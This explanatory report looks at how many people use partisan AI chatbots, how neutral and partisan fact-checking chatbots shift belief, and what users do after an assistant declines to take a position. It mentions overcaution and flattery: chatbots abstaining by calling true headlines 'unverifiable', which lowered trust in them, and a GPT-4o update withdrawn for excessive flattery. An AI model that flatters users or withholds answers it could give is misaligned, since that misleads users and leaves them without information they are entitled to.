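So far, few people use openly partisan chatbots, which suggests there isn't wide demand for an assistant that takes the user's side. Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026) found that 44 per cent of US adults ever use ChatGPT, 24 per cent use Gemini and 8 per cent use Grok, which its owner has promoted as an alternative to "woke" AI. In a March poll of 2,021 adults by Ipsos (2026) for the research group Epoch AI, 31 per cent had used ChatGPT in the past week and 5 per cent had used Grok. The poll didn't list Arya, an openly conservative chatbot from the social network Gab, or Truth Search, from Donald Trump's Truth Social, but only 2 per cent had used any unlisted service.

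Low use doesn't prove that demand is low, because these products may be worse. In tests for Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, Arya often gave inconsistent or garbled answers, and Truth Search, which runs on Perplexity, cited conservative outlets but still scored as liberal on political quizzes. A conservative assistant as capable as ChatGPT might attract many more people.

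*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues) found that Republicans and Democrats are about equally likely to use chatbots, at 49 and 50 per cent. They don't always choose the same ones. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026), the study Vox described, examined fact-check requests on X from February to September 2025. The people who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true for Perplexity. Both assistants answer on X, so the politics of X's users as a whole can't explain the split.

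These Republicans may have chosen Grok more for its reputation than for its answers. In the first round of Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study, published that May, participants rated the models from xAI, Grok's developer, as the second most left-leaning among those of the eight companies. Grok's answers moved right during 2025, but the study suggests that for part of the period, users who wanted a conservative assistant weren't reliably getting one.

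An assistant that one party regards as its own may also be less able to correct the other party's mistaken beliefs. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that fact-checks by language models improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. But when participants knew that a fact-check came from Grok, their response depended on their party. Naming Perplexity had no such effect.

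People on X use Grok mostly to find information and check facts, and much less often to get its opinion. *Grok in the Wild* (2026), a study of three months of activity on X, classed 51 per cent of interactions as information seeking and 21.7 per cent as fact-checking. Requests for opinions and advice on any subject, not just politics, made up 12.8 per cent.

### The pull of agreement

People offered a choice between two slanted assistants tend to pick the one on their own side. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent*, built two fact-checking chatbots that differed in the news outlets they searched and the political outlook they expressed. They showed 293 Americans examples of each chatbot's sources, such as the *Guardian* and MSNBC for one and Fox News and Breitbart for the other, and let them choose which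 to use. The left-leaning chatbot was the choice of 88.8 per cent of liberals and 75.4 per cent of moderates. Among conservatives, 64.2 per cent chose the right-leaning chatbot and the rest chose the left-leaning one.

The experiment didn't offer a neutral chatbot, so it can't show how many people would choose a partisan chatbot over a neutral one. The choice also didn't cut people off from the facts. Participants rated their trust in news headlines on a five-point scale before and after consulting the chatbot they had picked. When it correctly called a headline true, trust rose by 1.09 points on average, and when it correctly called one false, trust fell by 0.85. In a companion study that gave 412 people both chatbots in turn, the chatbot from the other side was nearly as effective as the one from their own. But both chatbots had instructions to consult independent fact-checkers where possible,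 and they were right about most headlines. A campaign's chatbot might not consult fact-checkers or be right as often, and participants also followed these two chatbots when they were wrong. In the companion study, trust in a true headline fell by almost a point when a chatbot called it false.

The chatbots sometimes replied that a headline was unverifiable, which is a kind of abstention on a factual question. These replies lowered trust in false headlines by 0.49 points in one study and 0.66 in the other. Trust in true headlines fell by 0.63 points in one study and rose by 0.19 in the other. He and colleagues had few such cases, and the changes weren't always significant, but people seem to have taken "unverifiable" as a reason for doubt more often than as no information. An assistant that declines to judge a true story may therefore leave the user less inclined to believe it.

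In *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, Hall suggests that people want neutrality on reflection but enjoy agreement in the moment. He offers this to explain why people rate neutral answers highly, yet in other research preferred chatbots that shared their politics, even though those chatbots left them less informed. OpenAI encountered this enjoyment of agreement in April 2025, when it withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because the model had become too flattering. The company said afterwards that it would rely less on users' short-term feedback in training.

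If Hall is right, surveys overstate how loyal people will be to a neutral assistant, because people reflect more when answering a survey than when arguing with a chatbot late at night. He proposes that assistants give a neutral answer first and then offer a menu of labelled perspectives, such as libertarian or socially conservative. People could then hear a partisan case without leaving the assistant. It is unclear how many would use the menu, because Hall built a prototype but reports no trial of it. He lists the effect on engagement among the things AI companies still need to study.

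Most people are also uncomfortable with using a chatbot to help decide which candidate to vote for, including 59 per cent of Republicans, 63 per cent of Democrats and 67 per cent of independents in Verasight's March poll. Many of them never use chatbots for politics, so their discomfort is weak evidence about the minority who do. But it suggests that an assistant that volunteered endorsements would put off many people, even if it attracted some who wanted one.

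Rival politicians could make that worse by accusing the assistant of bias. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, telling people that ChatGPT was biased against their party cut its success in correcting their misconceptions by 28 per cent. Such accusations would be easier to believe if an assistant took sides.

### After a refusal

No published survey or log data seem to record what people do next when an assistant won't take a position. Hall describes refusals as unpopular but gives no figures. The Claude data that Free Systems analysed contain only totals, so they can't show whether users who got no recommendation asked again or went elsewhere.

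Users could easily go elsewhere. Only 49 per cent of adults use any chatbot, but the shares who use each of the seven in Pew's survey add up to 116 per cent, so the average user has tried more than two. Someone who gets a refusal from Gemini may well have ChatGPT too. Others would turn to a search engine, where they would probably still read AI-written text, since six in ten American adults say they read the AI summaries above search results. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports that 15 per cent of 1,892 registered voters polled in May planned to seek political information from chatbots, but expected many more to encounter AI-written election information through Google. For most people, then, the nearest alternative to one mainstream assistant is another mainstream product, though partisans could still reach them through the sources that product draws on.

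Few people look further once they have an answer. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions in March 2024. Participants checked the links on only 193 of the 1,976 answers that linked to sources, or about 10 per cent. Links made people trust an answer more even when the researchers had picked the links at random. So a balanced answer may well end the search for most users, and partisans would have little chance to supply what it left out. A refusal gives people more reason to keep looking, but evidence on refusals is missing.

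Some existing records could help fill the gap. *Grok in the Wild* found that Grok replied to only about 62 per cent of the posts that called on it. Because X is public, researchers could check whether people who got no reply went on to ask Perplexity or got an answer from a partisan account instead. A missing reply isn't a political refusal, but it also leaves the user without an answer. Refusals disappeared from NewsGuard's audits over the year to August 2025, which allows a closer comparison. Some research companies record the browsing of volunteers, and their data from that year could show which sites people visited after a refusal and whether visits to partisan sites fell as the refusals stopped.
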